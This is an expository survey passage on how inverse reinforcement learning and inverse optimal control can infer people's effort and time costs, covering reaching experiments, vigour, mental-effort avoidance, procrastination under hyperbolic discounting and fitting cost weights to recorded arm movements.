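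This evidence supports splitting total utility into a task reward minus an effort cost, but with the discounted formula, the learner has to undo the discounting before it adds the effort back. For the best reach in the example, multiplying 309 by 1.36 and adding 80 gives the original reward of 500. Adding 80 directly to 309 would give only 389.

The form of discounting also affects the predicted speed. With exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same fraction every second, a forced wait before the movement lowers the utility of every movement duration by the same factor, so it should not affect speed. Shadmehr and colleagues cite evidence that people move more slowly after a forced wait, as the hyperbolic formula predicts.

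### Starlings and sustained force

In this formula, effort itself shrinks with time, which is surprising. Shadmehr and colleagues tested this on an earlier experiment with starlings, which could earn the same food by making several trips, either flying or walking to a closer site. Flying took 31.7 joules a second and walking took 2. The experimenters increased the number of walking trips until the birds switched to flying. The energy content of the food was also known, so Shadmehr and colleagues only had to fit γ.

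Time clearly mattered to the starlings. Given the measured times and energy rates, a bird that ignored delay should accept about 14 walking trips to avoid one flight, but the starlings accepted far fewer. A model that discounts both food and energy, with γ = 0.03 per second, had a squared error of 74, compared with 758 for a model without discounting.

The case for discounting the effort as well as the food is weaker. Shadmehr and colleagues call the fit poor when only the food is discounted, but that model's squared error was 109, much closer to 74 than to 758. The correlation was 0.99 for all three models, so it does not distinguish between them. Exponential discounting of both food and energy also fitted as well as hyperbolic discounting.

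Their other test concerns isometric force, in which the muscles pull but nothing moves. In an experiment by Körding and colleagues, people produced one force for a certain time, then another force for a different time, and chose which they would rather repeat. Holding a force for longer than about half a second made little difference to the choice. The energy a muscle uses in this task grows roughly in proportion to force × time. Dividing this energy by 1 + γT makes it level off as T grows, which matches what people chose. The discounted energy had a correlation of 0.92 with the data, compared with 0.62 for undiscounted energy and 0.67 for undiscounted squared force.

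Morel and colleagues give a different reason for the flat curve. Very short forces have to start and stop abruptly, which makes them hard to control, and this difficulty may have made the short holds feel worse than their force alone would. The longest holds also lasted only a couple of seconds, so they are weak evidence that holding a heavy box for ten minutes is hardly more effortful than holding it for five.

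### Force or energy

Morel and colleagues asked people directly which of two movements took less effort. Participants moved a handle that resisted with a constant force, tried both movements, and then had to repeat the one they judged easier, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. A computer adjusted the resistance of one movement after each choice, continuing until the two seemed equally effortful. Every trial lasted the same time, so nobody could finish earlier by picking the shorter movement.

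In an experiment with 17 people, the distance of a reach had no measurable effect on how hard it seemed, but its duration had a large effect. Reaching 12 cm against 6 newtons (about the weight of 600 grams) seemed as hard as reaching 20 cm against the same force, provided both took the same time. A reach of 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons seemed as hard as one of less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. People also judged movements towards the middle of the body easier than movements away from it, probably because the inward movements use stronger muscles.

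A further experiment, with 16 other people, measured how effort grows with force. It compared two identical reaches in a row with a single reach against a stronger force, on the assumption that doing something twice takes twice the effort. If each of the paired reaches is against 9 newtons and effort is proportional to force, the single reach should match them at 18 newtons. If effort grows with the square of force, the match should come at √(2 × 81), or about 12.7 newtons. For two participants whose results are described in detail, it came at 12 and 14 newtons. Across the group, the best-fitting exponent was 2, with a 95% interval of 1.56 to 2.48 for the average. The model also has a constant for the effort of moving against no resistance.

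Morel and colleagues argue that metabolic energy doesn't explain these results. The energy of a reach at a fixed duration grows almost in proportion to its distance, yet their participants ignored distance. They think people choose between movements using something close to the squared muscle commands in motor-control models. In a commentary on the study, *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, Cos (2017) agrees that energy alone is unlikely to explain choices. He adds that different kinds of movement need different energy formulas, and that no one yet knows whether the result about distance holds for movements other than reaches against resistance.

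In response, Summerside and Ahmed measured energy use instead of inferring effort from force. They recorded how much energy twenty people used while reaching against each of five levels of resistance. The participants then made 150 choices between a guaranteed five minutes of reaching without resistance and a gamble, such as a 63% chance of five minutes against strong resistance, with quiet sitting otherwise. They knew they would have to carry out three of their choices, picked at random.

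Summerside and Ahmed modelled the subjective cost of effort as energy raised to a power. The average power was 1.04, with a 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.21, so on average people disliked each extra joule about equally. A model with a power of 2 did much worse. Individually, though, 13 of the 20 people departed from a linear pattern, eight by overvaluing large efforts and five by undervaluing them.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because energy can grow faster than force, and a cost that is linear in energy would then look curved when plotted against force. Summerside and Ahmed suggest this, but their evidence is slight. A squared curve explained 97% of the variation in average energy across the five resistances and a straight line explained 95%, so the curvature in energy seems too small to account for an exponent of 2.

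In their data, the group's average energy use predicted a participant's choices better than that participant's own measured energy use did, which counts against the idea that people consult their own energy use. Noise in the individual measurements could explain this, but so could a sense of effort that depends on something other than energy. During the choices, one to five red dots also represented each resistance, and Summerside and Ahmed acknowledge that the dots may have influenced participants' judgement.

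When a person can split a load, the assumed relation between effort and force affects what a household learner infers about their preferences. Suppose someone carries 10 kg of books in two trips of 5 kg, leaving aside the effort of walking. If effort is proportional to force, one trip would take the same effort as two, so the learner will conclude that the person likes making separate trips or dislikes full boxes. If effort grows with the square of force, one full load takes 100 units and two half loads take 50 in total, so the lower effort explains the choice.

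The hand-grip studies that Morel and colleagues review disagree about the shape of the effort curve, reporting quadratic, S-shaped and hyperbolic ones. Many asked people for forces near their maximum, where effort has to rise sharply. They also rewarded people with money, which can be so attractive that moderate effort hardly affects the choice. A person's starting point may also change the weight they put on effort. In *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making*, people choosing between reaches cared more about avoiding an increase in effort over a reference level than about gaining a decrease. A single λ would then be too small for increases and too large for decreases.

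Morel and colleagues also found that their participants' choices depended on the ratio of the two efforts, or equivalently on the difference between their logarithms. A person who can easily tell 2 units from 4 will find it hard to tell 20 from 22, but the softmax choice model with a cost of λ × effort treats both gaps alike. The plain difference in effort predicted which movement people would choose almost as often as the logarithmic difference did (68.3% of cases against 68.7%), but it was clearly worse at predicting how consistently they would choose it. A learner that uses the plain difference should therefore usually find the easier option but will overestimate how reliably people pick it when both efforts are large. The experiment didn't vary reward, so it can't show how a logarithmic scale of effort would combine with a task reward.

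### Inferring a time cost from chosen durations

A person who moves faster than they would to minimise effort alone must be losing something by taking longer. The duration they choose shows how much, because a person who is free to set the pace will slow down until a little more delay loses them as much as it saves in effort.

Write L(T) for the effort cost of a movement that lasts T seconds and G(T) for the time cost. The person minimises L(T) + G(T), and at the minimum the slope of the sum is zero, so

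G′(T) = −L′(T).

Here G′(T) is the marginal time cost, the cost per second of making the movement last slightly longer, and −L′(T) is the effort saved per second by doing so.

Suppose the effort cost follows the squared-force law and equals 0.02/T³, in units of task reward. Its slope is −0.06/T⁴. If the person takes 0.5 seconds, then T⁴ = 0.0625, and the cost of time at that duration is 0.06/0.0625 = 0.96 per second. If the cost per second is constant, as in the formula for total utility, κ is 0.96.

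A movement over a different distance tests whether κ is constant. Over twice the distance in the same time, all the forces double and their squares quadruple, so the effort cost becomes 0.08/T³. With κ fixed at 0.96, the person should take 0.71 seconds. If the person takes 0.65 seconds instead, the marginal time cost at that duration is 0.24/0.65⁴, or about 1.34, so the marginal time cost increases with duration. By observing movements over many distances, a researcher can find the marginal cost at many durations and integrate it to get G.

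The inferred time cost depends on the effort model. If the true effort cost is twice what the researcher assumes, the true time cost is also twice the estimate, so durations determine the time cost only relative to effort. The model also magnifies differences between people, because the marginal time cost varies with the inverse fourth power of duration. Someone who makes the same movement in half the time has a marginal time cost 16 times as high under this model.

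The discounted formula of Shadmehr and colleagues also implies a marginal time cost. Where the formula's slope is zero, the energy saved per second by slowing down equals γ × utility. This is about 309 joules per second in the example with a reward of 500 joules, and about 692 with a reward of 1,000. People hurry more for a larger reward because they have more to lose by delay. A learner with a fixed κ would wrongly attribute the faster movement to a higher cost of time rather than a more valuable outcome.

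Cos gives an example of how movement speeds can help to interpret choices. He fitted a model with three parameters, for the scale of reward, sensitivity to effort and discounting, to the average durations of 12 kinds of reach. He then kept these parameters fixed and predicted which of two targets people would choose in the same experiment, fitting only the randomness of choice. The predictions matched the observed pattern. This is encouraging for a learner that can time a person's movements, though the data were averages over a group.

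### Individual differences in vigour

Berret, Castanier and colleagues applied the marginal method to individuals. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* (2018), 38 young adults pointed at targets on a large screen with a straight arm, turning only at the shoulder, at whatever pace they found comfortable. The movements came in ten sizes, from 5° to 95°. Each block of 20 movements lasted 75 seconds regardless of speed, so moving faster did not end the session sooner or reduce the time spent holding the arm up.

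Average speed ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second. Each person's movement duration increased almost linearly with movement size, on average from about 0.67 seconds for the smallest movements to 1.4 seconds for the largest. Berret and colleagues defined vigour as the inverse of this line's slope, so a vigorous person takes little extra time to move farther. Some people were two to four times as vigorous as others. Differences between people accounted for 72% of the variation in vigour, differences between one person's sessions for 11%, and differences between blocks within a session for 17%. Timing a person once therefore gives a learner useful information about how that person will move next time, at least in the same task.

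Vigour depends on a person's arm as well as their impatience, so it does not measure impatience directly. Suppose the 0.5-second reach in the example is made by someone whose arm is 41% harder to turn. The squared forces needed for the same movement double, and with the same time cost of 0.96 per second, this person will take 0.59 seconds. A learner that assumed both arms were alike would estimate this person's time cost at 0.48 per second, half the true value. Berret and colleagues avoided this error by estimating the mechanical properties of each person's arm from body measurements. They used squared torque as the main effort cost, with a small penalty on jerk to bring the peak speeds up to human levels.

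The time costs that Berret and colleagues inferred rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off, with the steepest point at 1.2 seconds on average. They chose this S-shaped curve after looking at the data, though they had found the same shape in earlier studies with other models of the arm and of effort. Wong and colleagues got durations roughly like people's from a time cost that rose linearly at 25 joules per second, a rate they chose to match the average speed. A linear cost may therefore be good enough for some predictions even if it is not the true shape.

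Berret and colleagues then compared each person's results with questionnaires on proneness to boredom and on impulsivity. People more prone to boredom tended to have a steeper time cost, and boredom proneness explained 24% of the variation in steepness (p = 0.002). This association held when the researchers changed the effort model. Boredom proneness explained only 11% of the variation in vigour (p = 0.038), and since the researchers tested several traits and measures, that result could easily be chance. Impulsivity had no significant link with steepness or vigour.

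People whose arms were harder to turn also appeared to have a larger time cost overall, but this seems to be a product of the model. They moved no more slowly than the other participants, so a model that assigned a higher effort cost to the same movement needed a larger time cost to explain their speed. The relationship disappeared when Berret and colleagues used jerk alone, which ignores the weight of the arm. A household learner that overestimates how tiring a job is for someone could likewise overestimate how much that person minds the time.

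People may differ more in how they respond to effort than in how they respond to time. In *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, slow movements affected people's decisions more clearly than energetic ones did. Of 31 people, 7 in one task and 10 in another responded to effort in the opposite way to that expected. The study suggests that having to move vigorously may have energised these people generally, so that they also decided faster.

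### What the time cost contains

The inferred time cost includes anything that grows with duration and that the effort model omits. Berret and colleagues list possibilities besides impatience, such as the energy needed to hold the arm up, the attention a slow movement requires, and the corrections needed as small errors build up. They cite a report that cosmonauts did not greatly slow their reaches after a month of weightlessness, so gravity can't be the whole explanation.

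Reward discounting does not fully explain why people avoid slow movement either. When people follow a target that moves slowly and smoothly, they make a series of short, jerky movements instead of one smooth one. *Synchrony in Joint Action Is Directed by Each Participant's Motor Control System* points out that the target sets the duration of this task, so moving in bursts does not bring the reward sooner. Slow movement must have some other cost, perhaps because it is hard to control.

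Berret and colleagues also argue that the discounted effort of Shadmehr and colleagues can't by itself explain why people avoid slow movements. In the 10 cm example, energy divided by 1 + γT hardly changes between 1 and 2 seconds, and it is lower at 1.5 seconds than at 0.87 seconds, the duration that uses the least energy. A person who minimised discounted effort would therefore choose the slower reach. Yet participants in the study by Morel and colleagues judged longer reaches more effortful than shorter ones against the same force. Berret and colleagues prefer to leave effort undiscounted and add a separate cost of time, which may include reward discounting and everything else that makes slowness unpleasant.

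The household robot's designer has to decide which parts of this mixture belong in κ. The strain of holding an arm out is an effort cost that the effort model left out, and it would disappear if the person could rest the arm on a table, but boredom would remain. All of these estimates also come from movements that last a second or two, and the marginal method can infer a time cost only over the range of durations that people choose. κ measured on such reaches is therefore poor evidence of how much the same person minds forty minutes of washing up.

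## Mental effort, tedium and procrastination

Many household jobs take little physical effort but a lot of thought. Someone who puts off a tax return is avoiding hard or boring thinking, and may do so for weeks, far longer than any reaching experiment lasts. Models of such behaviour need a penalty for thinking as well as one for moving. Depending on the model, the penalty applies to each step of planning, to attention and mental control, or to each day of tedious work.

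### The price of looking ahead

Let V(n) be the expected value of the plan a person finds by thinking n steps ahead, and let each step cost c. The best number of steps is the one that maximises

V(n) − c × n.

If each further step helps less than the one before, the person should take another step as long as V(n + 1) − V(n) is greater than c.

For example, someone with an afternoon of errands can go to the nearest shop and decide the rest as they go, or plan the route first.

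| Steps planned | Value of the plan | Net value if c = 1.5 | Net value if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The person plans two steps if c = 1.5 and three if c = 0.75. An observer who sees the person plan two steps can infer only that c lies between 1 and 2, and even this requires knowing how much the errands matter to the person. Someone with c = 0.75 who cares half as much about the errands also plans two steps.

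Planning takes effort before a person chooses, and people save that effort by leaving some options undiscovered. A learner therefore cannot correct for it by adding it back to one option's value, as it can with the effort of carrying a box. If a person has to plan three steps ahead to find the best route but stops at two, they will take the second-best route every time. A learner that assumes they considered both routes will infer a stronger preference for the second-best one with every repetition, and no fixed correction will cancel this error. The learner has to work out which routes the person considered.

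People seem to ration their thinking. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) modeled planning by combining task rewards with a penalty for the information processed while planning. People's reaction times in two experiments were consistent with the model's predictions. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment on whether people learn to match their planning to its costs and benefits, in which some participants adapted and others struggled. For people who struggle, the amount of planning is a poor guide to c.

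### Attention and mental control

Attention can also take effort. Suppose a person throws plastic pots into the general waste without reading the labels. One pot in five is recyclable, and the person values putting a pot in the right bin at 1. Reading the label would raise the chance of choosing the right bin from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.2. If the effort of reading has a disutility of 0.3, the person won't bother. A learner that assumes the person knows which pots are recyclable will wrongly infer that they don't want to recycle them. If the same person values putting a battery in the right bin at 5, and would also guess correctly 80% of the time, reading its label gains 1, so they read it.

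Economists call this rational inattention. Rawat and Rust describe work that incorporates it into IRL by recovering both a person's reward and their cost of acquiring information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to people who decide when to stop gathering evidence, for example during a search.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers, each with different weights on three attentional heuristics, and estimated those weights from 125 trajectories per driver. It also presents evidence that ordinary IRL can fail to capture how a driver with limited attention makes decisions. The simulated drivers' biases had a known form, so these tests don't show that real drivers' attention works the same way.

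The best-known evidence that people avoid mental effort comes from the demand selection task, which Kool, McGuire and colleagues introduced in 2010. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes the procedure. On each trial, a person picks one of two patterns, and a coloured digit appears. Depending on the colour, they judge either whether the digit is odd or even, or whether it is above or below five. One pattern nearly always leads to the same type of judgement, while the other often requires switching between the two types. The instructions let people choose either pattern and favour one if they come to prefer it.

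In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, a large study with this task, 811 people chose the easier pattern 65% of the time on average. Under the softmax choice model, a person who does this has log-odds of about 0.6 in favour of the easier pattern. The log-odds equal β times the difference in value between the two patterns, which may reflect more than mental effort. People answered 95% of the easier trials correctly and 93% of the harder ones, so some may have been avoiding mistakes. Switching also tends to slow people down, so the harder pattern tends to take longer.

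People with higher IQs avoided the harder pattern slightly more, so avoidance is not simply a sign that someone finds the task too difficult. They may have noticed sooner that one pattern was harder, which the experimenters do not tell people. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* cites evidence that people who notice the difference avoid the harder pattern more.

How strongly people prefer the easier task depends on the tasks on offer. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 people mostly chose to follow a colour cue over the harder task of judging numbers of items, and the average rate of choosing the cue was 87%. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted for each person's skill and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. People were mostly indifferent, and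 some preferred the harder level. For those who preferred it, a learner that always treats mental work as a cost would give the effort term the wrong sign.

### Measuring one person's planning costs

*Measuring the costs of planning* (Felso, Jain and Lieder, 2020) introduced a method that uses Bayesian IRL to measure how costly planning is for each person. Bayesian IRL calculates how probable each possible reward function is, given the person's behaviour. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) expanded the model and tested it on several groups of people.

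The task is a game that makes part of a person's planning visible. Players guide a spider along three-step routes through a web in which each location is equally likely to hide a gain or a loss. The amount is 2 or 4 game dollars at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second and 24 or 48 at the third. Before the spider moves, players can click on any location to reveal its gain or loss for one game dollar. Each click represents thinking about one possible outcome.

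At the start, every route has an expected value of 0. If a click on an outer location reveals a gain of 24 or 48, the player can go there. If it reveals a loss, the player can take another route, whose expected value is still 0. The click is therefore worth (24 + 48 + 0 + 0)/4 = 18. By the same calculation, a click on a first-step location is worth only 1.5. The model assumes that players compare each click's worth with its price as if they would start moving right after that click, and that they then choose by the softmax rule.

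The total cost of a click is a weighted sum of five terms. The first is a basic effort cost for every click. The second is a depth cost, which is three times as high for an outer location as for a first-step one, and the third is a distance cost for moving the cursor. The other two penalize exploring the web in any order other than forward or backward. Suppose a player's depth weight is 7 and the other weights are 0. An outer click then costs 21, more than the 18 it is worth, and a first-step click costs 7, more than its 1.5, so the player will move without looking. An observer who saw only the spider's aimless route might conclude that the player did not care about the money.

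To estimate the weights, Felso calculated how probable each person's clicks were under about 31,000 combinations of weights and randomness, and kept the combination that made the clicks most probable. This reverses the usual IRL problem, because the experimenter sets the task reward and the learner estimates the cost. The method also assumes that everyone values the game money equally, so a player who cares little about it will appear to have a high planning cost.

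For 122 simulated players with known weights, the estimated weights correlated with the true ones at 0.88 for distance, 0.77 for depth and 0.54 for basic effort. Felso then tested the method on 335 people, adding a wait after each click as an extra cost. In one condition, players waited 7 seconds after a first-step click, 12 after a second-step click and 17 after an outer one. People clicked less than half as often with the waits as without them. From the estimated weights, Felso could tell whether a person's added depth cost was high or low with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for basic effort was 51%, but longer basic waits had not reduced clicking any more than shorter ones, so there was little for the method to detect.

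However, a wait is a time cost, so the experiment shows that the method can roughly detect a cost that rises with depth, but not that it measures the mental effort of thinking ahead. The effort of moving the cursor could also be mistaken for mental effort, since the outer locations are also the farthest away on the screen. The model with all five costs best fitted a group of 122 real players as a whole. When Felso compared models person by person, a model with only the distance cost was the best explanation for about 19% of people, more than any other model. In a further study of 710 people, the weights did not predict how people described their own planning in daily life.

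Other researchers infer how much a person computes without assigning a penalty to computation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent each person as running a planning algorithm for a limited time, and estimate that time together with the person's goals. Their models matched or outperformed softmax models at inferring destinations from routes, interpreting what people meant, and predicting chess moves. The inferred limits correlated with players' skill and with the difficulty of the task. These limits don't explain why a person stops thinking. A chess player who stops early may dislike the effort or may be unable to plan any further ahead.

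### Alice and the nine days

A learner can know exactly how tedious a task is and still misread the person doing it. Steinhardt and Evans show this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or relax, for an immediate reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she delays and is unavailable after the ninth. The learner knows that the tedium is −1 and has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

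One learner assumes that Alice is optimal apart from softmax noise. After Alice relaxes for six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that finishing the task isn't worth the work to her. This inference is sound given the assumption. If R were greater than 1, working today would always be at least slightly better than working tomorrow, so Alice would work with a probability of at least 50% each day, and the chance of her relaxing for all six days would be at most 1 in 64. If R were well below 1 and her choices had little noise, six days of relaxing would be almost certain.

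Then Alice does the work. Someone who chose reliably would have done it on day one if she cared about the task, and would hardly ever do it if she didn't. The learner can therefore explain the whole record only by assuming that Alice's choices are very noisy. Such choices carry almost no information about R, so the learner's estimate of R returns to about where it started.

The second learner in the example allows that Alice may discount hyperbolically, as in the reaching model but over days, so it never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Suppose that R is 2.5, that the reward arrives one day after the work, and that a cost or reward D days away counts for 1/(1 + D) of its full size. These invented numbers leave out the slight loss from delay. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she decides to work tomorrow. The next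 day the values are the same, and she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone any longer, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Each delay requires her to believe that she will work the next day.

Exponential discounting would not produce this pattern. If working today has a positive value, working tomorrow has the same value multiplied by a factor below 1, so Alice would either start immediately or never start. A learner that allowed only exponential discounting would therefore misread her much as the first learner does.

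Both learners in the example subtract the correct cost of work. The first goes wrong by assuming that Alice gives today's tedium the same weight as tomorrow's. A learner can also assume the wrong form of the cost. Suppose the effort cost of Alice's work is 3 on the first eight days, while her children are at home, and 1 on the ninth, when they are out. With R = 2.5 and no discounting, she would again wait until the last day. A learner that fixed the cost at 1 and allowed discounting could fit her behaviour, but would wrongly expect her to procrastinate over other tasks.

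Steinhardt and Evans point out that much of the available data consists of short records of many people, but long records of one person would be more useful. Six days of data on Alice, for example, would not include the evidence against the learner's conclusion.

Including several models of delay helps only if one of them is close to the truth. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, tested a more flexible approach, in which the learner infers a demonstrator's biases from data without being told which to expect. This avoids a wrong assumption about timing but gives the learner more ways to explain the same delay.

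### Discounting or costly look-ahead

Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to what happens soon. In the hyperbolic discounting explanation, people know about the later outcome but value it less when they choose. Felso and colleagues suggest instead that thinking further into the future takes increasing effort. They report that a higher cost of considering future outcomes "may be associated with" present bias and with acting without planning.

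*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes exponential discounting, which gives later rewards less weight without limiting how far ahead a person looks, from a planning horizon, which sets a limit. A reward of 100 that is 12 steps away is worth about 28 to someone who discounts by 10% a step, and nothing to someone who looks only ten steps ahead. The paper cites a route-prediction model with a ten-step horizon that did at least as well as one with no limit. Its own method lets the depth of look-ahead vary with the situation.

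Felso compared the explanations by adding a discount for each step of the spider's web and a parameter for attitudes to risk. The larger model fitted people's clicks better, even allowing for its extra parameters. But when Felso used it to simulate players, the number of outer locations they clicked on correlated only weakly with the number real people clicked on (0.23, compared with 0.59 for the model with costs alone). Discounting is also an odd explanation for this game, because players receive their winnings as a bonus, so money from the third step reaches them no later than money from the first.

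On its own, the depth cost explains a lack of planning better than it explains why people look only at nearby locations. It makes a first-step location a better first click than an outer one only when the depth weight is above 8.25, and at those weights neither click is worth making. The model needs noise or one of its other costs to produce short-sighted clicking.

Costly look-ahead could also explain Alice's delay, but only if her horizon lengthened as the deadline approached. If the reward always lay beyond her horizon, she would see only the tedium and would not work even on the ninth day. Suppose that thinking through the benefits of finishing the paper has an effort cost of 0.5. On the early days, doing this thinking today rather than tomorrow gains her almost nothing, so she doesn't do it. On the last day it gains her 1.5, the reward of 2.5 minus the tedium, so she thinks about it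 and then works. A perfectly consistent planner would notice that she will have to incur this cost tomorrow anyway, so this explanation also requires Alice to be somewhat short-sighted.

In both accounts R is 2.5, but they differ on what Alice wants done about the delay. If the effort of looking ahead holds her back, she has no objection to starting early, and a robot could get her to start on the first day by showing her what finishing would bring. If she discounts hyperbolically, she already knows what finishing would bring, so a reminder would change nothing. Her preference also depends on when she is asked. With the same invented numbers, she would choose ten days beforehand to do the work on the first day rather than the second, but would rather wait once the first day comes. A learner that has correctly inferred R still has to decide which of these preferences the robot should follow.

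## Estimating effort weights from recorded movement

Physical movement, unlike thought, is directly observable, and cameras can record a reaching arm a hundred times a second. Inverse optimal control uses such recordings to estimate how much a person minds each kind of physical effort.

### The procedure

The standard version has five steps:

1. Record the movement, for example by tracking markers on the shoulder, elbow and fingertip.
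2. Choose candidate cost terms, such as mechanical energy, squared torque or jerk, and give each one a trial weight.
3. Using a model of the person's arm, solve for the movement with the lowest total cost under those weights.
4. Compare that movement with the recording.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 3.

Researchers call this a bilevel method because the search for the weights contains a second search, for the best movement. It is slow because every change to the weights requires solving step 3 again, which can take minutes. The search can also get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though very different weights would fit better, so researchers repeat it from several starting points.

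### One person correcting an error

In the simplest case, the researcher can do the whole estimation by hand. Suppose a person is steering a cursor back to a line. At each step, the cursor starts x cm from the line and the person moves it u cm closer, leaving an error of x − u. The cost of each step is qx² + ru², where q is the weight on error and r is the weight on effort. The person minimises the total cost over all remaining steps.

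Because both terms are squares, the lowest possible total from an error of x is px², for some number p. The person therefore chooses u to minimise ru² + p(x − u)², the effort of this correction plus the cost of the error it leaves. Setting the slope to zero gives u = Kx, with K = p/(r + p), so the person removes the same fraction K of the error at every step. With this choice, ru² + p(x − u)² comes to p(1 − K)x². The total px² must equal this amount plus the qx² for the current error, so p = q + p(1 − K), or p = q/K. Putting this value of p into the formula for K gives

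q/r = K²/(1 − K).

We can read K directly from the recording. If successive errors are 8, 4, 2 and 1 cm, the person removes half the error each time, so K = 0.5 and q/r = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This person weights a squared centimetre of correction twice as heavily as a squared centimetre of error. Someone who removes 80% of the error each time has a q/r of 3.2, and gives effort less than a sixth as much weight relative to error as the first person does.

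The researcher can estimate only the ratio of r to q from the recording, because a person with q = 1 and r = 2 moves exactly like one with q = 10 and r = 20. The researcher can set q to 1 and call r the effort weight λ, but λ is then measured in squared centimetres of cursor error. To learn how much effort the person would make for clean cups, the researcher needs a task in which the person must trade effort against clean cups.

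The estimate of q/r can also be very sensitive to mistakes in measuring K. If K is really 0.9 and the researcher measures 0.95, the estimate rises from 8.1 to about 18. People who correct nearly all of an error give effort little weight compared with error, but the exact ratio is hard to estimate.

### Caution about noise

Because of muscle noise, large corrections miss by more than small ones. Suppose each correction in the example has a random scatter with a standard deviation of c times its size. A large correction now risks creating a new error, so the person makes smaller ones even if effort costs them nothing. Repeating the derivation with this noise gives

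r/q = (1 − K)/K² − c²/K.

A learner that ignores the noise estimates the effort weight using only the first part, (1 − K)/K², which is too high by c²/K. For example, with c = 0.5, a person who doesn't mind effort removes 80% of the error at each step (K = 0.8). The learner estimates this person's effort weight as 0.31, when the true value is 0.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, built noise of this kind into the inference. They also allowed for sensory noise, so the person acts on an estimate of where their hand is, and the researcher can't see that estimate. They track what the person probably believes at each moment and use this to predict the next recorded position. They then choose the cost weights that make the whole recording most probable.

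They first tested the method on simulated reaches, for which they knew the true weights. The three weights set the penalties for the effort of each command, the speed left at the end of the reach, and the acceleration left at the end. The typical error of the estimates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. When the inference ignored the noise that grows with the command, the error rose to 1.766. Assuming constant noise of the right average size reduced the error only to 0.702, and with real data a researcher wouldn't know that average in advance.

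Schultheis and colleagues also fitted real reaches by a rhesus monkey, and movements simulated with the fitted weights looked much like the recorded ones. The monkey's true weights are unknown, so this test can't show that the estimates were right. The study included no human reaches. The method also treated the noise levels as known. In the cursor example, a learner that assumed c = 0.25 when the true value was 0.5 would still infer an effort weight of 0.23 for the person whose true effort weight is zero.

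### Operators who leave small errors alone

The cursor example assumes that effort grows with the square of the correction, so very small corrections take almost no effort. Under this assumption, a person would correct every small error, but real people often leave small errors uncorrected.

Hara, Inoue and Maestre (2021), in *Data-Driven Human Modeling*, estimated an operator's "tendency toward laziness" with a different cost function, which combines the size of the error with the absolute size of each control action. Each millimetre of a correction, including the first, adds the same amount to the cost, so a small error may not be worth correcting.

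Suppose a person chooses each correction u to an error of x cm separately, minimising (x − u)² + 4|u|. Reducing an error of x slightly lowers the squared-error term by about 2x per centimetre and raises the effort term by 4 per centimetre, so the person stops when 2 cm of error remain. They cut an error of 10 cm or 5 cm to 2 cm, and ignore an error of 1 cm. A learner that assumed squared effort would have to infer a different effort weight for each error, because the person removes 80% of the largest, 60% of the next and none of the smallest.

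Hara and colleagues extended their model to account for how operators recognise a situation and move in response, and demonstrated it in an experiment with a toy game. Accounting for recognition is sensible because an operator who leaves a small error uncorrected may not have noticed it. The operator may also have noticed the error and not cared, in which case "laziness" would be the wrong name for the quantity that the method estimates.

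### Mixed costs in arm movement

A cursor has one error and one correction, but an arm movement has many properties that a person might want to keep small. Researchers used to test one candidate cost at a time, and several of these costs fitted ordinary reaches about equally well. The idea of estimating a mixture of costs comes largely from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011).

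The experiment was designed so that different costs would predict clearly different movements. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip. The bar had no marked target, so they could choose what height to touch. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for 2,000 reaches in total, each lasting about 0.7 seconds.

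Berret and colleagues offered the fitting procedure eight candidate costs:

- jerk of the hand
- jerk of the joint angles
- acceleration of the joint angles
- squared torque
- torque change
- mechanical energy (the total work done by the joints, counting braking as well as pushing)
- "neural effort", which stands for the activity of the nerve cells that drive the muscles
- a geodesic cost, which favours the shortest path when distance depends on the energy of motion

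They looked for one set of weights per person that would reproduce the average fingertip path from all five postures. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the best movement, as in the cursor example, so only seven of the eight weights were independent. They fixed the weight on joint acceleration at 1 and adjusted the others. Fitting the weights for everyone required solving for the best movement about 10,000 times.

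For 15 of the 20 people, the best cost was essentially a mixture of mechanical energy and joint smoothness (low acceleration or jerk of the joint angles). Across the group, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and smoothness about 35%. Torque change and neural effort contributed almost nothing. The average error of the fitted paths ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm across people.

These percentages are shares of the total cost, and they can differ greatly from the weights. For one typical participant, the geodesic term had a substantial weight but contributed less than 1% of the cost, because the quantity it multiplied was small. The size of a fitted weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies, so reading the weights as a ranking of what people care about is misleading.

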